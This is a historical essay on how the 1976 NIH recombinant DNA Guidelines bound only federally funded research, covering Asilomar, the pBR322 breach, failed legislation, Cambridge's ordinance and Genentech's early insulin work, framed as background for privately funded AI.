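# How commercial biotechnology grew outside the research-funding rules after Asilomar, and what that suggests for privately funded AI

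## Recombinant DNA, the Asilomar meeting and the 1976 NIH Guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources and copying them inside a living cell. American researchers developed the method in the early 1970s, and much of today's biotechnology industry depends on it. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, issued safety rules for this work, called the NIH Guidelines. The rules were binding only on research that NIH funded. That same year Genentech was founded with private money to sell products made with the technique, and other companies followed. What did and didn't restrain those companies matters again now because the companies building the most capable AI systems don't need public research money either.

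### How a gene is cloned

A gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for one protein. Most of a bacterium's genes are on its chromosome, but some are on plasmids, small separate rings of DNA that replicate on their own. Plasmids make cloning possible because the cell copies any DNA that researchers splice into them.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a government notice containing the rules and a draft study of their environmental impact, describes how recombinant DNA is made. The experimenter breaks open bacteria, extracts the rings of DNA called plasmids, and cuts each ring with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts DNA only at particular sites. She then cuts DNA from another organism in the same way. The cuts leave short "sticky" ends that pair with one another, so when she mixes the two batches, some of the rings close with a piece of foreign DNA inside. Another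 enzyme, ligase, seals the joins. She puts the rings back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece along with the rest of their DNA each time they divide. Finally, she picks out a cell that carries the piece she wants and grows a population from it, called a clone.

EcoRI, the enzyme that made this easy, came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, in the spring of 1972. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. (Donald Fredrickson directed NIH when it issued the Guidelines, so this is an insider's account.) By the middle of 1974 researchers had put toad DNA into the same bacterium.

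Copying a gene in a bacterium is useful for research, but the commercial value lay in getting the bacterium to read the gene and make the protein too. Bacteria are cheap to grow and double quickly, while some human proteins were very hard to get. NIH listed human growth hormone, which doctors could obtain only from cadavers; the clotting factor that haemophiliacs lack; and human insulin, because the animal insulin that diabetics used seemed likely to run short. But in 1976 nobody had yet shown that a bacterium would faithfully read a gene from an animal. The best evidence that it might was a piece of yeast DNA that had let a defective strain of *E. coli* make an amino acid it previously couldn't.

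The hazard depended largely on that same unproven step. To explain why DNA from animals close to humans called for more caution, Fredrickson used the example of a bacterium that could produce insulin, the same organism that companies most wanted. He thought such a "rogue" bacterium could be a benefit under containment, but a nuisance or possibly a danger if it could survive in nature.

### The accident people feared

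Geneticists used *E. coli* because they knew it better than any other organism. Unfortunately it is also a normal inhabitant of the human bowel. The laboratory strain, K-12, does not usually settle there, but it stays alive on its way through, and on the way it might pass a plasmid to a hardier relative. So the scenario ran roughly like this: a laboratory worker swallows or inhales some bacteria, the foreign DNA finds a home in the gut, and a harmless microbe turns into one that secretes a toxin or a hormone, or shrugs off antibiotics, or carries genes from a virus that causes cancer. The worker then infects other people. (The discussion was about accidents; on weapons, NIH cited a government lawyer's opinion that the treaty banning biological weapons already covered them.)

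The first safety concern was cancer. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put a hybrid containing it into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* part of the work. There was little evidence that SV40 harmed people. Several million people had received early batches of polio vaccine contaminated with the virus, and by 1973 the available data suggested no change in their cancer rates, though the scientists who reviewed the data thought a more thorough study was needed.

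There was also a reasonable argument that most recombinant bacteria would die out, because a cell carrying genes it doesn't need should grow more slowly than its competitors. In NIH's example, a new strain that starts at 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart falls to one part in a million within 207 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour. The argument fails when the inserted gene helps the cell, such as a gene for antibiotic resistance. NIH knew of no instance in which the technique had created a hazardous organism, but it had very little data, and many of the experiments that would have supplied more were the ones people feared.

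### The pause

In June 1973 Boyer described the new results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal summer meeting for specialists. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The discussion took about half an hour on the last morning. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, to set up a committee. They also voted to publish the request. The letter appeared in *Science* that September and warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

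The Academy turned to Berg, who met with a handful of colleagues for one day in April 1974. In July they published their response, signed by eleven people, including Boyer and Cohen. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains did not already have, and linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They wanted people to weigh carefully whether to join animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the director of NIH to appoint a committee to evaluate the risks and write guidelines.

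The pause was voluntary and carried no penalty, but Fredrickson describes it as a real halt. This is plausible for a small field whose members met constantly and read each other's results. The request to NIH had the longest-lasting consequences, since it gave the job of writing the rules to the agency that paid for the work. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought this was an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

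### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and the rest from a dozen other countries, by Fredrickson's count. Berg chose the invitees himself from among the leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended. Four lawyers also spoke.

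No one attended as the representative of an organisation. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the public had to take part in the decision. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it. Few of them had first-hand knowledge of infectious disease. When one working group presented its proposals, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience of handling the organisms that cause them. They rather sheepishly admitted to having too little. Fredrickson later conceded in his short account, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, that experts on infection would have had a better sense of how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic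 germ.

One camp wanted the research to go ahead without restrictions. The other, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, thought the dangers demanded limits, or at least that scientists would do better to write their own rules than to have outsiders write them. The wish to avoid outside rules was strong. On the third evening, the lawyers explained negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor might gain authority over laboratories. Fredrickson reports that the scientists came away determined to close ranks and finish what they had started.

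The most useful technical idea came from Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. He pressed for what became known as biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weakened to survive outside the laboratory if they escaped. Until then, discussion had focused on physical barriers such as walls and air filters. Brenner's approach gave researchers who lacked a high-security building another way to resume work, and some of them stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

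The organisers spent the last night drafting a statement and presented it to the participants on the final morning. An overwhelming majority agreed that work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the call for a pause the previous summer. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen.

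### What the Guidelines required

NIH had created the Recombinant DNA Molecule Program Advisory Committee, which became known as the RAC, in October 1974. It first met immediately after Asilomar and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Detailed rules took another sixteen months. The first full draft drew many letters, most of them complaining that it was too lax. In December 1975 the committee considered three versions and voted on them item by item. Fredrickson then insisted on a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented, and held it in February 1976. He issued the Guidelines on 23 June. They were considerably stricter than the Asilomar statement, and their drafters acknowledged that, without data, hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon".

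The guidelines matched the protection to the estimated danger on two scales. The first was physical containment, graded P1 to P4. At P1, scientists worked on an open bench with ordinary good technique, in a room the public could enter. P2 added limits on access during experiments, a steam steriliser somewhere in the building and a ventilated cabinet for work that produced a lot of spray. At P3, the laboratory was behind controlled doors, air flowed inward from the corridor, and scientists opened vessels only inside a cabinet. P4 required a separate building or a sealed zone of the kind used for the most dangerous known germs, with airlocks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air, and few such facilities existed.

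The second scale is biological containment, which for *E. coli* runs from EK1 to EK3. EK1 is ordinary K-12 with plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other bacteria. EK2 requires a further weakened host or plasmid, and laboratory tests showing that the foreign DNA has no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the lab. EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977 the RAC had approved three EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

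A laboratory that wants a mouse gene but does not know which fragment holds it can cut up all of the mouse's DNA and clone every fragment, which biologists call a "shotgun" experiment. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists this at physical containment level P3 and biological containment level EK2, because nobody knows what else is among the fragments. If the laboratory purifies the fragment it wants to 99 percent before cloning and can show that it holds no harmful genes, it may lower either level by one step. Once it has a well-studied clone that it can show to be harmless, it may work at P2 and EK1 with NIH's approval.

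The same shotgun experiment on DNA from adult human tissue required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. Since no EK3 system existed, only the handful of P4 laboratories could do it. Human genes can make proteins that act on human bodies, and human tissue can harbour human viruses, so the ranking was reasonable on the assumptions of the time. It also put the DNA of greatest interest to a drug company near the top of both containment scales, unless the company could start from embryonic tissue or purified material.

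NIH ruled some experiments out altogether for the time being:

- cloning DNA from the more dangerous disease agents, or from viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated a moderate cancer risk;
- deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as those of botulism, diphtheria or snake venom;
- making recombinants from plant pathogens that were likely to be more virulent or to attack more species;
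- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment on purpose;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, where this could spoil a drug's use in medicine or farming;
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC made an exception for work of direct benefit to society.

The scientist in charge of each project estimated its hazard and proposed containment levels. The university had to set up a biohazards committee, later called the institutional biosafety committee, to certify to NIH every year that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. The outside scientists who judged grant applications for NIH checked the containment levels. NIH did not ask the local committee to decide them, and the RAC had argued against giving it that task. The RAC handled hard cases, approved the weakened strains and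 revised the rules. In July 1976 it had fourteen members, all from universities, research institutes or government laboratories. Thirteen were scientists or physicians and one was a professor of government. Scientists came under this system by applying to NIH for funding, and the penalty for breaking the rules was losing that funding.

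## How a condition on research grants stopped at private laboratories

The NIH Guidelines were a condition of funding. A university scientist who took NIH money for recombinant DNA work in 1976 agreed to follow them, and NIH could enforce them by withdrawing the money. The Guidelines did not bind a company scientist who took no public money, because Congress had given NIH funds to spend on research but no power to police research that others paid for.

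### Guidelines and regulations

In the United States, an agency can issue regulations when Congress has authorised them by statute. Regulations have the force of law for everyone the statute covers, and the agency can usually seek fines or a court order against violators. A guideline attached to a grant needs no such statute, since the agency is only setting terms for its own money. Fredrickson could therefore issue the Guidelines on his own authority, and no law required the public hearing he held. The text mostly used "should", though NIH changed some instances to "shall" after the hearing.

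Fredrickson preferred the weaker form partly because he thought a regulatory agency's formal procedures would make the rules too hard to change as evidence came in. The worry was sensible, but NIH had not written any procedure for revision into the Guidelines either, and they barely changed for two and a half years.

McGarity and Bayer's legal survey, *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* (1983), found that NIH had used its only penalty, withdrawing funding, just once. The threat still mattered, because most academic biologists could not run a laboratory without grants, and even an investigation could hurt. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history by Cook-Deegan, describes the case of Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines and thought the dangers "imaginary". An environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed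 agreement on file for his experiments. His recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months before the investigators cleared him. The problem was paperwork, and Harvard, NIH and Thomas shared the blame.

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the approval he needed. The NIH Guidelines covered experiments with molecules made with federal money, so they still applied to his work abroad. NIH ended several of his grants and attached the report of its investigation to his future applications. His breach of the rules protecting patients was the more serious offence, so the case is only partly a test of the Guidelines. NIH had no comparable penalty for a scientist whose salary and equipment came from investors.

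### How far the money reached

Other federal funders soon adopted the Guidelines. In May 1976 NIH asked its parent department, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), to have the President bring the relevant agencies together. The White House did nothing until September, when President Ford sent the letters that set up a Federal Interagency Committee. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits had written to him in July, urging him to extend the rules to all federal and private research. The agencies that funded research readily agreed to use the Guidelines. McGarity and Bayer point out that the text still technically bound only NIH-sponsored work, but virtually every other agency had made compliance a condition of its own support.

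The condition also spread within institutions. At first it applied only to the funded project, so a university could in principle run an NIH project under the Guidelines and a privately financed one outside them. NIH later closed this gap. Under the general applicability rule in its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994), an institution that takes any NIH support for recombinant DNA research must follow the Guidelines in all such research, whoever funds it. The Guidelines therefore applied when a company hired such a university to clone a gene, but not when the company cloned it in its own building with its own staff and took no NIH money for recombinant DNA research.

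### The pBR322 case

The best-documented breach of the Guidelines happened at a university with NIH funding. In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. They needed a vector, the plasmid or virus that carries foreign DNA into a bacterium, and NIH had certified only two plasmids for use with mammalian DNA. Researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had built a better one, pBR322, and Boyer had asked NIH to approve it.

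The RAC provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January while it waited for more data. Under the Guidelines, the director of NIH still had to certify it before anyone could use it. Boyer phoned from Miami to tell a colleague in San Francisco about the approval, and the colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich began using pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene, and another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, used it for rat growth hormone. Cook-Deegan thinks they had simply misunderstood the rules. This is believable, since the NIH office often announced even formal decisions by telephone and was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed".

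The researchers' later conduct is harder to excuse. On 4 February they learned at a laboratory meeting that NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining their existing ones until early March. By then an NIH official had confirmed to Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, that they could not use the plasmid. William Rutter, the head of the department, telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH, and they agreed that the clones should be destroyed. Rutter later testified that he had meant the call "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In April NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, and he cloned the gene again. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt.

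The university's biosafety committee learned very little of this. Its chairman heard rumours from a technician in May. He reported to the committee in June, but its members did not realise that anyone had broken a rule. William Gartland, who ran the NIH office for the Guidelines, apparently found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, rang him with questions. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. A Senate hearing followed in November, and the investigations at UCSF and NIH ended in "no further action".

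In December 1995 a federal judge reexamined the events in a patent dispute between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly. He found that the researchers had knowingly violated the Guidelines after 4 February and that Ullrich had kept purified DNA from the clones. The judge relied on evidence that neither investigation had uncovered in 1977. The university was appealing when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997.

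The breach put nobody in danger. Tests soon showed that pBR322 was one of the safest plasmids available, so the rule had pushed Ullrich towards a worse one. The Guidelines also clearly affected behaviour at UCSF. By Rutter's account, the researchers had held back their work while they waited for a better plasmid, and they gave up the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned and did the work again. But the system for detecting violations worked badly. The people responsible for reporting the breach had the most to lose from doing so, and it became public only through a journalist. NIH could at least demand an explanation from UCSF afterwards, but it had no right to demand one from a company it did not fund.

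### Section 361 and the gap in existing law

Two environmental groups argued that the government already had the power to regulate private laboratories. In November 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the secretary of HEW to make the Guidelines binding on everyone immediately, while he held hearings and wrote permanent rules. They relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which allows federal health officials to make regulations "to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" and to enforce them through inspection, disinfection and other measures.

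They argued that a bacterium carrying foreign DNA might infect a laboratory worker, survive outside and infect other people, and that any illness it caused would then be a communicable disease. HEW's own regulations defined that term broadly enough to include illness from a microbe's toxic products, and NIH had described its highest containment level as suitable for organisms that could cause serious epidemics. They reasoned that a risk real enough to justify that level of protection was real enough for section 361 to apply.

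Section 361 was a weak legal basis for regulating private research because it is about communicable disease, and nobody knew of a recombinant organism that had caused any. To apply it to all private recombinant DNA research, HEW would have had to argue that all such research might spread disease, including work on harmless genes in weakened bacteria. A company could have challenged that in court with a fair chance of winning. The section was also poorly suited to preventing damage to crops or wild species.

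Other statutes covered only parts of the problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protected workers, but not the staff of state universities. The Toxic Substances Control Act applied to chemical substances and exempted small quantities used in research. Transport law governed shipments of dangerous microbes, and drug law governed products. Government lawyers agreed that the President could not regulate unfunded laboratories by executive order without a basis in statute. In the spring of 1977, Fredrickson reports, the Interagency Committee concluded that extending the Guidelines to all research in the country would require a new federal law.

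McGarity and Bayer were more optimistic about the existing statutes. They called section 361 a "broad authority" and wanted the agencies to use the powers they had, with a special law to follow if those proved inadequate. But they were mainly concerned with factories and the large-scale release of organisms, where statutes on pollution and products were more useful. The committee had been looking for one set of rules for every laboratory.

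### The bills in Congress

The Interagency Committee also proposed a law to regulate the "production or use" of recombinant DNA molecules. This wording covered both research and pilot production, because it is hard to say where one stops and the other begins. Laboratories, including those run by companies, would need a federal licence and would have to register their projects with the government. A single national standard would override local rules. HEW turned these ideas into a bill, which Kennedy introduced as S. 1217 on 1 April 1977. He then rewrote it radically, giving the job of regulation to a new national commission.

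H.R. 11192, which came before the House in February 1978, was a milder attempt to apply the NIH standards to laboratories without federal funding. According to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, both bills got through committee but neither reached a floor vote. S. 2234, which Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced in January 1980, would only have required companies and others outside the Guidelines to notify the secretary of HEW of their genetic engineering work. Congress took no action on it.

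Supporters of a law started from the fact that a dangerous organism is equally dangerous whoever paid to make it. Under the Guidelines, NIH forbade its grantees to do certain experiments it considered too hazardous, but companies were free to do all of them. The environmental groups made this point in their petition, and it is hard to answer if one accepts NIH's estimate of the hazards. At a House hearing in 1977, Congressman George Brown said that accidents in pesticide research had been far less serious than the harm from manufacturing and using pesticides, so the commercial side of the new technology deserved at least as much attention as the laboratory. NIH officials also wanted a federal law to prevent a patchwork of conflicting local ones. Fredrickson called this "Balkanization" and counted it among the most serious threats of the period.

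Many scientists opposed legislation, although they had largely accepted the Guidelines. They argued partly that the danger now looked smaller. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had favoured strict controls, told Fredrickson in April 1977 that his own research had changed his mind. Others were finding that genes moved between species in nature. The scientists also distrusted statutes for a fast-moving field, because Congress would be slow to correct a law based on what the Guidelines' drafters had admitted were guesses.

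The penalties also alarmed scientists. An early bill from Senator Dale Bumpers, S. 621, contained a liability clause that the Interagency Committee thought would force institutions to buy extensive insurance or stop the research. In February 1977, NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. An acrimonious forum at the National Academy of Sciences two weeks later ended their remaining indifference. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, then led a vigorous lobbying campaign.

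That campaign was one of several reasons the bills failed. Supporters of a law disagreed bitterly over whether it should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. The RAC's review system seemed to be working by then, and HEW later added more members from outside science to the committee. The first cloned mammalian genes also gave legislators reason for hope as well as fear. Cook-Deegan suggests that the outcome might have been different if the pBR322 violation had come out in the spring of 1977, when Congress was most inclined to act and scientists were asking it to trust them. *Science* did not publish the story until 30 September. On 26 October, at Senator Robert Byrd's request, S. 1217 went onto the Senate's list of "subjects on the table", where it stayed.

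Cook-Deegan concludes that a heavy-handed or inflexible law would have been a serious mistake, given how useful the research became and how little harm it caused. That is a reasonable judgement about licensing every laboratory, but it isn't an argument against S. 2234. The bill's duty to notify would have been a small burden on companies and would have given the government a list of who was doing what. By 1980, however, there was no momentum to pass even this modest requirement.

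With no law extending the Guidelines to the private sector, HEW's secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the regulatory agencies in December 1978 to use their existing powers to do so. NIH developed a procedure for companies to submit their work for review voluntarily.

### What a city could do

Cambridge, Massachusetts, had meanwhile regulated the research by law, which Congress would not do. A city can regulate a hazardous activity within its boundaries no matter who finances it. In 1976 Harvard planned to refit a laboratory there for work at a higher containment level, and Cambridge Day reports that objections from members of Harvard's biology faculty and from the public led to council hearings that June. The city imposed a moratorium and set up a review board made up mostly of residents with no scientific training, according to the American Public Health Association (APHA, 2000). The Harvard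 Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and reached a unanimous finding. In February 1977 the council voted unanimously to let the research proceed under a city ordinance.

That ordinance made the NIH Guidelines enforceable as local law in the City of Cambridge and added some requirements. Each institution's biohazards committee had to include a representative of the laboratory technicians and report regularly to a new city committee. Staff had to have safety training, and the premises had to be free of rats and insects. The commissioner of health could close a laboratory that broke the rules, and the fine was $200 a day. The city banned any experiment that called for more protection than P3 with EK2.

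The table follows the mouse "shotgun" experiment, which NIH rated at P3 with EK2, through three laboratories in the spring of 1977.

| | University with an NIH grant for the work | Company with no federal money | Company in Cambridge with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | NIH Guidelines, as a condition of the grant | No binding rule; the company may follow the Guidelines if it wishes | NIH Guidelines as city law, plus the city's own requirements |
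| **Checker** | NIH's grant reviewers for the containment level; the university's committee for facilities and training | Nobody outside the company | The company's biohazards committee, which reports to the city's committee |
| **Sanction** | Loss of NIH funding | None from NIH; a possible lawsuit if someone comes to harm | $200 a day and possible closure |

The contrast was greater if the DNA came from adult human tissue. The university would have needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories, the company in Cambridge could not have done the experiment at all, and the company elsewhere could have done it on an open bench.

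In April 1981 the Cambridge council extended the ordinance, mainly to deal with firms that wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* records a vote of 8 to 1 and an amendment that made the firms share the cost of the enforcement staff. Other Massachusetts cities, including Fitchburg, Springfield and Lowell, also applied the NIH rules to every institution within their limits. Lowell could fine a laboratory and revoke its permit. Maryland passed a state law and repealed it in 1982. The City of Cambridge's current *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) expressly includes corporations, and if NIH abolishes its Guidelines, the last version will remain in force in Cambridge.

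The 1981 extension did not keep Biogen out of Cambridge. The young Swiss company was planning to come to the city while the council debated the extension, and its officials said they would be happy to follow the NIH rules. It opened its laboratory in 1982. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had led the opposition to the research and cast the only vote against the extension, attended the opening. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, he said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes". The Boston area later became the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

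Several scholars think the ordinance helped the industry. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call it the most restrictive in the country and argue that it unexpectedly made the city friendly to business and anchored the industry there. The historian Robin Scheffler, in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, also finds that local rules enabled the industry to operate. He suggests that the rules provided certainty, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). Laboratories are expensive, and lenders and property developers needed to know that the city would not suddenly prohibit the work inside them.

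Cambridge's ordinance may plausibly have caused its biotechnology boom, but the city also had Harvard and MIT, and companies founded by professors had strong reasons to stay near them under almost any rules. The rules were also loosening. In July 1981 NIH exempted most work with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, Johnson notes, and about four-fifths of all recombinant DNA studies used that strain. The history is therefore good evidence that a binding local law did not drive the industry out, but much weaker evidence that the law caused the boom, since nobody can observe Cambridge with the same universities and no ordinance.

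### When the government declined to pay

The federal government funded recombinant DNA research and attached conditions to the grants. But it refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization, the fertilization of a human egg outside the body, so it had no grants in that field to attach conditions to.

In Cook-Deegan's account, HEW's rules in the 1970s barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilization unless a national Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project. The board found some of the research acceptable and recommended changes to the rules, but the secretary of HEW never accepted its advice. In 1980 the board's money went to a new presidential commission on bioethics, and the board closed. The rules still required its review, which no project could now get, so a provision for case-by-case judgement became a ban on funding.

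The research continued in private centres, funded by patients' fees, donations and other non-federal money. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, observed that the freeze on funding had removed the government's most direct means of influencing infertility treatment and embryo research. Cook-Deegan goes further, saying that the government could no longer control or even monitor the work. Doctors still needed medical licences and patients could still sue, but no federal body reviewed the clinics' experiments as the RAC reviewed recombinant DNA work. From 1996 Congress used the annual budget to bar NIH from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. Cook-Deegan writes that legislators imposed such bans knowing that the same research would continue privately.

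## How Genentech turned cloned DNA into a business

Fertility clinics could do without federal money because patients paid them. Genentech had nothing to sell when it started, so its founders needed people to pay for laboratory work years before there was a drug. They raised money from venture capitalists, then a drug company, then the stock market, and at each stage the company had to show that one more step worked.

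Two of Genentech's early scientists described these years to the historian Sally Smith Hughes in *Scientist and Patent Agent at Genentech* (Kleid, 2002) and *Senior Scientist at Genentech* (Yansura, 2002). Both men still worked for Genentech, which had pledged a million dollars to the Berkeley oral history programme that recorded them. The company's lawyers reviewed the transcripts but asked for no changes.

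### Seed money and borrowed laboratories

Robert Swanson was out of work when he approached Herbert Boyer about starting a company. Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that bought shares in new and risky businesses, had let him go. *In Pursuit of Unicorns* (Harris, 2024) repeats the usual story that a ten-minute appointment turned into several hours in a San Francisco bar. The two men put in $500 each and incorporated Genentech on 7 April 1976. Swanson then persuaded Thomas Perkins, a founding partner of his former firm, to invest $100,000 for a quarter of the company. Perkins and his partner Eugene Kleiner had started with a fund of $8 million, according to the University of San Francisco's *From Google to Genentech*, so they were risking little more than 1 percent of it.

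The founders first planned to raise $3 million, build a factory, hire people and see if the idea worked. Perkins thought venture capital should never openly fund pure research, and this was pure research. In a documentary quoted in SKMurphy's *Something Ventured* (2016), he recalled that his solution was to eliminate the biggest risk first, as fast as possible. He persuaded the founders to contract the crucial experiment out to two institutions that already had laboratories and staff, which cut the estimated start-up cost to $250,000. These figures come from decades-old memories, so they are probably rough.

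The biggest risk was that bacteria might not make a human protein at all, and Perkins was paying to find out whether they could. UCSF's *Biotech's Birthplace* (2025) obscures this risk by describing bacteria as protein "factories" before it mentions Swanson approaching Boyer.

### The test with somatostatin

The team chose somatostatin, a hormone made of only 14 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Because it was so short, chemists could build a gene for it from scratch. Arthur Riggs was a biologist at the City of Hope, a hospital and research centre near Los Angeles. He had already worked with Boyer's laboratory to clone another piece of synthetic DNA, the lac operator, which helps switch a bacterial gene on and off. Richard Scheller, a graduate student at Caltech, made the first pieces of somatostatin DNA, but they didn't work. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at the City of Hope, took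 over and made new ones. In Boyer's laboratory, Herbert Heyneker and Francisco Bolivar joined the pieces and cloned the gene.

At first they could detect no hormone. Swanson later told Hughes that his heart sank, because he thought the technology had failed. In fact, the bacteria's own enzymes were destroying the small protein before anyone could measure it. In 1977 the researchers solved the problem by attaching the new gene to the end of the gene for beta-galactosidase, a very large bacterial protein. The bacteria then made somatostatin as a short tail on a protein that survived, and the researchers cut the tail off with a chemical, cyanogen bromide.

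Genentech could now justify having its own laboratory. In December 1977 Boyer telephoned Kleid, a chemist at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation south of San Francisco, and invited him to dinner with Swanson. Kleid expected to talk about supplying DNA. He had assumed that Genentech just paid for research at universities, and was surprised that it wanted premises and employees. The founders told him that they had venture capital and that money from larger companies was coming, but he couldn't tell whether they had signed any contracts. Kleid joined in 1978, as did David Goeddel from his laboratory. When Yansura arrived that June, the company had been in its South San Francisco building for a few months.

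### Building the insulin gene

Insulin was a larger problem of the same kind, with two chains, A and B, of 21 and 30 amino acids. Biochemists already knew the order of the amino acids and the genetic code, in which each group of three DNA letters, called a codon, specifies one amino acid. So they could design a gene for each chain without isolating the natural gene. Most amino acids have several codons, and the City of Hope team picked the ones that *E. coli* uses most.

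Making the DNA had been extremely slow until then. Kleid had trained at MIT with the Nobel laureate Gobind Khorana, whose method gave very pure DNA, but it took Kleid six months to make a piece twelve letters long. Itakura used a different chemistry, the triester method, which cut one purification step from a week or two to a day but damaged many of the molecules. Kleid estimated that perhaps one joined molecule in a hundred came out right.

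Cloning made that acceptable because each bacterial colony carries copies of a single DNA molecule, so the researchers could read the DNA from several colonies and keep one with no mistakes. They also built the gene for the B chain in two halves, with a cutting site between them, so they could combine a correct left half with a correct right half. Kleid thinks it was luck that the fast method suited cloning so well, since Itakura had adopted it without cloning in mind.

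The rest followed the somatostatin procedure. One strain of bacteria made the A chain and another made the B chain, each attached to beta-galactosidase. Goeddel cut the chains off, separated them from the other bacterial protein and mixed them so that some paired up correctly. Chemists had already separated and rejoined the chains of animal insulin, so there was good reason to expect this to work, but it still took Goeddel about a month at the City of Hope, sometimes working twenty hours a day. A commercial test kit, which used antibodies that bind to insulin, finally gave a positive result, though the amount was barely detectable.

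### How the Guidelines treated a synthetic gene

Genentech's insulin genes coded for a human protein, but they counted as non-human under the NIH Guidelines because chemists had made them with different codons and without some segments of the natural gene. "In some ways it was absurd," Yansura said. The company could clone them "in the open", while its main rivals, Walter Gilbert at Harvard and Howard Goodman at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), needed a P4 laboratory to clone the natural human gene.

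The distinction had some basis, since a synthetic gene contains only what the chemists put there and can't bring in a hidden virus as human tissue might. But Fredrickson's "rogue" insulin-producing bacterium would be the same hazard wherever its gene came from. Genentech's first strains were unlikely to cause such an accident, because each made only one insulin chain, attached to a huge protein that left it useless as insulin. They were treated more lightly because their DNA was synthetic, though, and a synthetic gene for a fully active hormone would have been treated the same way.

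Gilbert's group had got bacteria to make some rat proinsulin, the single protein from which the body makes insulin. The news alarmed Genentech until its scientists learned that the gene came from a rat. Gilbert could not have used a P4 laboratory at Harvard to work with the human gene, because Cambridge had banned experiments at that level. His group took the work to a high-containment laboratory in England, and Genentech produced human insulin first.

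### Did freedom from the rules give Genentech its lead?

Kleid's time at SRI is the best evidence that working outside the NIH Guidelines helped Genentech. At SRI he depended on NIH grants, and he wanted to clone the lac operator, a harmless piece of bacterial DNA. SRI didn't have the biosafety committee that the Guidelines required, so he had to help set one up, and a vice president objected that the research would attract protesters. Getting permission took a year. Genentech announced human insulin only nine months after Kleid's dinner with Boyer and Swanson, so it could have lost the race if it had faced a similar delay.

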